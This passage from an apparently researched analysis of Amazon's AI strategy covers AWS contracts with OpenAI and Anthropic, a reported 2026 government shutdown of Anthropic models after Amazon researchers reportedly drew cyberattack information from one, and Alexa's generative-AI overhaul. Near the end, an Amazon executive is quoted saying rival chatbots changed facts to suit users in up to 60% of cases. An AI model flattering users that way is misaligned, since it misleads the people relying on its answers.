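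OpenAI has also committed to using Trainium, which matters more for the chip than for AWS's total sales. While computing is scarce, AWS could probably find new customers for Nvidia chips that Anthropic no longer wanted. It would have more trouble finding customers for Trainium chips, because fewer companies have software that runs well on them. OpenAI has the engineers to adapt its models and needs enough computing to use a great many chips. Its commitment also weakens the suspicion that Trainium is good enough only for a company in which Amazon has invested heavily, although Amazon has invested in OpenAI too.

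AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts Amazon's contracts with the two AI developers at $248 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure covers computing in general, so it may include Nvidia chips. OpenAI has not disclosed most of its cancellation terms.

If AWS counts all $248 billion in its backlog, the two companies account for about 43% of it. OpenAI makes Amazon less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on AI developers as a group. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so one may gain business that the other loses, which would leave Amazon fairly well protected. A general fall in demand for AI would hurt both.

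Selling OpenAI's models on Bedrock also gives Amazon a reason not to favour Anthropic too heavily. Jassy told investors in October that "there is not one tool to rule the world", as Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*.

I think the relationship is a strength for AWS's finances and a dependence for Trainium. AWS could replace 6% of its revenue, or somewhat more, while customers are waiting for capacity. Few other Trainium users can do what Anthropic does for the chip, and OpenAI's commitment only partly solves that problem.

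### The June 2026 dispute over Claude

In June 2026, Jassy reportedly told the US Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to get information about cyberattacks. The government then ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the account of Jassy's role to The Wall Street Journal.

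Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested in Anthropic and earned money when its cloud customers used Claude, so it stood to lose if the government restricted Anthropic's best products. But it also developed its own models and sold those of Anthropic's competitors, so it could gain some of the business Anthropic lost. And if its researchers had found a real danger, Amazon had good reason to tell the government, whatever the effect on its investment.

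The report does not establish why Jassy spoke up. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth far more than Amazon was likely to gain from a few months of weaker competition, which makes a purely commercial motive less plausible. Officials may also have had other reasons to act. Still, Anthropic had to consider that a company that had access to its models, owned a large stake in it and controlled much of its computing might also complain about it to the government.

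The two companies kept working together. By October, AWS was offering a newer version, Fable 5.1, on Bedrock, and Anthropic's prospectus still included the ten-year commitment to AWS.

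## Whether Amazon can rebuild Alexa with generative AI

Barr has no documented view on Alexa either. Business Insider published a story about the assistant's costs in July 2026, but the outlets that repeated it didn't name the reporter.

AWS can do well in AI by selling other companies' models, but to rebuild Alexa, Amazon has to turn those models into a product that people can rely on at home.

### How the older Alexa worked

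Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 with the Echo smart speaker. The assistant ran on small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules, as Goldman (2024) explained in the Fortune investigation *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*. The software converted speech to text, matched it to a command on a fixed list and picked out the details. For example, "Turn on the kitchen light" became a command (switch on) and a target (the kitchen light). This was fast and predictable, but Alexa could do only what its programmers had anticipated.

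A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text and builds its answer by repeatedly predicting what should come next, so it can handle wording that no programmer planned for. According to MacStories' *New York Times Declares that Voice Assistants Have Lost the ‘AI Race’*, former Apple, Amazon and Google employees told The New York Times that this difference explained why voice assistants seemed primitive next to ChatGPT.

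A former intern on the Alexa team gave Goldman the example of a user who says, "I can't see, turn it all on," and means the lights. In the first months after ChatGPT came out, nobody had proved that a language model could turn that sentence into the right action.

### Why a language model was hard to add

A language model produces text, but controlling a lamp requires an API call, an exact instruction in a fixed format. The model has to choose the right device and get every detail of the call right. Amazon wanted it to do this for hundreds of thousands of devices and services. In its 2023 preview of the new Alexa, Amazon called this "one of the unsolved challenges" with language models.

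Small error rates add up when a request involves several actions. One of Amazon's examples was a spoken request for a bedtime routine that would make an announcement, dim the lights upstairs, turn on the porch light and start a fan. If the model got each of the four actions right 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would still set up about one routine in 13 incorrectly.

Speed matters more for a voice assistant than for a chatbot. Chatbot users can read an answer as it appears, but someone who asks Alexa to turn on a light expects it to come on at once. A large model generally takes longer to respond than a simple matching system. Spoken answers also have to be short because listeners can't skim them.

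Amazon also has to cover the cost of each request, and a request to set a timer brings in no money. Amazon said in 2023 that Alexa handled tens of millions of interactions an hour. Even 20 million an hour comes to about 175 billion a year. If, for illustration, a language model cost a tenth of a cent more per request than the old system, switching would add about $175 million a year. At one cent more, it would add about $1.75 billion.

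Amazon could limit these problems by keeping the old system for simple commands and using the language model for conversation. A former Alexa manager told Goldman he had thought Amazon would need to run both systems, at least for a while. His superiors did not want to consider it and planned to move everything to the new system.

### The delayed overhaul

In September 2023 David Limp, then Amazon's head of devices, showed the new Alexa to reporters. After he said "Alexa, let's chat", it talked about his favourite football team in a cheerful voice and wrote a message to his friends about the next game. Amazon promised American customers a free preview "soon". Rohit Prasad, the scientist in charge of the work, thought the change was as big as Alexa's original launch, and Amazon had cut some of its bureaucracy to move faster, as Albergotti (2023) reported in *Alexa, will generative AI make you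 more useful?*

Amazon aimed to release a test version in early 2024, according to Fortune (2025), but the launch slipped by about a year. Some early testers thought the new Alexa fell short of ChatGPT, and others complained that it droned on.

More than a dozen former employees told Goldman in 2024 that the new Alexa had failed Amazon's own test for release and that the demonstration had made it look much closer to ready than it was.

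One problem was a shortage of training data. Alexa's customers had learned to speak in short commands, so Amazon had few real conversations to train on and had to generate artificial ones. Amazon had trained its model on 3 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, while Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

Amazon's team structure made things worse. Separate teams handled home devices, music, shopping and other areas, and each wanted to adapt the same model to its own requests. Training the model on music could make it worse at controlling the home, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One scientist said that finding settings to suit 12 areas was "almost a lottery". If these accounts are right, Amazon still had far too much bureaucracy.

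The former employees also said that Amazon had put AI products for its cloud customers ahead of Alexa, and that the Alexa team had too few of Nvidia's newest chips. Amazon called the details "dated", said it had hundreds of thousands of AI chips and denied that Alexa had lost priority. The former employees said privacy concerns had kept the Alexa team from using Anthropic's Claude, even though Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic. Amazon said that was false, but declined to provide evidence of how the new Alexa was using Claude.

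Goldman's anonymous sources had all left the company, at least one of them in a layoff, so they may have had a darker view of the project than the people who stayed. But their account of the delay has held up. Amazon was still trying to overcome technical problems in January 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI* (2025). Some of the people who left had doubted that the new Alexa would ever be ready, but that was too pessimistic, and Amazon announced it the following month.

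### Alexa+

Amazon named the new version Alexa+. According to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, it can hold a conversation and act as an agent, carrying out tasks such as making purchases and booking tables through other companies' services. Kantrowitz reported in his newsletter, Big Technology, that it uses both Amazon's own models and Claude, and costs $19.99 a month for people without Prime, Amazon's paid membership programme. Prime members pay nothing extra.

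Amazon was now openly using Claude in Alexa, regardless of what, if anything, had kept it out in 2024, so Alexa is one more Amazon product that relies partly on Anthropic. A February 2026 headline on Fortune's *Amazon Alexa* page suggests Amazon may also have considered working with OpenAI on the assistant.

Del Rey (2025) tried Alexa+ for Fortune in July and found it "pretty good". Fortune asked in the headline whether that was enough for a comeback almost two years after the first demonstration.

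Availability is no longer much of an obstacle. Hively reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026) that all Prime members can now use Alexa+ on Echo devices and tablets, in an app and on the web. British users got the web version in July 2026 (Wilmot, *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK*, 2026). Amazon launched an early version in Japan on October 29. The early version is free for now, but people without Prime will later pay 3,000 yen a month, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

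Amazon is also selling new hardware for the assistant. Keith (2026) announced three tablets with Alexa+ built in, starting at $229, in *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*. Later in October, Amazon (2026) added five products for the home, including a bedside clock and a 16-inch display. Between the two launches, it replaced Daniel Rausch with Aidan Marcuss as head of Alexa, according to Dunya News' *Amazon shuffles Alexa leadership following high-end tablet release* (2026).

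### What 600 million devices are worth

Optimists about Alexa usually start with its reach. People have more than 600 million devices that work with it, and Amazon knows a lot about what its customers buy and watch. Kantrowitz argued in *Generative AI Meets Alexa* that this combination could make Amazon the leader in AI assistants. Amazon can upgrade speakers that people already have at home, while a competitor has to persuade them to buy a device or open an app.

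Panos Panay, who succeeded Limp, makes a similar argument about family life. He told Fortune (2025) that Alexa+ could keep track of small things for families, such as whether the pets have eaten, which restaurants someone has vetoed and what groceries they regularly order. That would be harder for a chatbot on one person's phone, because only one member of the household talks to it.

Amazon's Alexa devices are an advantage, but they have not been enough in the past. Amazon had sold half a billion by 2023, and ChatGPT, which had no hardware of its own, still made Alexa look old. Some of the 600 million devices are presumably no longer used.

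Amazon's purchase records can help Alexa work out which dog food a customer means by "the usual", but they are much less useful for teaching a model to converse. Goldman's sources said the shortage was in conversational data.

### Whether Alexa can earn its keep

Before the overhaul, Alexa's division reportedly lost billions of dollars a year. Amazon mostly saw the assistant as a way to keep customers engaged and gather data for advertising, according to Goldman. Customers used it to set kitchen timers and answer trivia questions, which lead to few purchases. A language model worsens the finances at first because each answer costs more, whether or not the customer buys anything.

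Subscriptions probably can't make up the difference. Amazon would need about 4.2 million people paying $19.99 a month to bring in $1 billion a year, and many of the people most interested in Alexa already have Prime. The fee may do more to encourage people to join Prime than to raise money directly.

That leaves shopping. Jassy said in 2026 that customers were using Alexa+ twice as often as before and placing three times as many orders through it, according to Bonggolto (2026) in *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks*. These are the right measures if the old Alexa's problem was that people didn't shop with it. But the number of orders may still be small if it was small to begin with, and the first people to switch were probably the most enthusiastic.

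Amazon has published larger numbers for Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in its online store. More than 400 million customers used it over 12 months, and Americans who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). The 400 million figure counts people who used the store assistant, not people using Alexa+ at home. The 50% difference doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more, because shoppers may have more questions about expensive items, such as laptops, that they would have bought anyway.

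Amazon also decides which other assistants can use its store. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, a Meta AI agent that can shop for users. The next month, Jassy told investors that few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". He said he expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use on Amazon, and noted that it already has their purchase history, address and payment details.

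Those are real conveniences, and Jassy said he expects to work with outside agents eventually. But while Amazon keeps a competitor out of its store, Alexa's success there is weak evidence that customers would choose it over the competitor.

### Reliability and the cost of doing more

There seems to be no good public measurement of how often Alexa+ does what people ask. The closest is a claim by Rausch, who was still running Alexa when the Association for Advancing Automation (2026) interviewed him for its podcast in June. He said that two well-known chatbots were much too willing to change the facts to suit the user, and that even the better one did so 60% of the time in a comparison with Alexa. That is useful for judging a chatbot, but it has little to do with whether Alexa+ carries out requests such as turning on a porch light.

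Sceptics don't have much better evidence. Pero (2026), in *The AI Voice Assistant Arms Race Is Far From Over*, wrote that most users did not share the companies' enthusiasm for the new assistants. He had not tested Alexa+, but he had used Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, at length. He found that it understood natural speech better than its predecessor but still misheard requests and gave wrong information. Alexa+ uses similar technology and may well have the same faults, but his experience can't show how common they are.

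Pero was responding to Business Insider's July story, which described internal plans for a more capable version of Alexa called Moonraker. Alexa+ can already call a car, but Moonraker would handle several connected tasks in one request, such as ordering a ride and texting a friend. That makes reliability more important, because a mistake in an early task can spoil the later ones.

Moonraker's graphics chips could cost more than $100 million in 2026, which would make it the most expensive new Alexa+ project, according to Bonggolto's summary of the story. Amazon was testing Moonraker with more advanced Anthropic models and preparing hundreds of Nvidia chips for it, even though Amazon has its own Trainium chips. The rising cost of the models alarmed some executives, and one proposal was to delay Moonraker or scale it back. Amazon declined to comment.

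Amazon can easily afford to rebuild Alexa. The projected cost is about 0.05% of the company's planned capital expenditure for 2026. If its managers were arguing over a sum that small, they were probably less worried about finding the money than about whether a better Alexa would earn it back.
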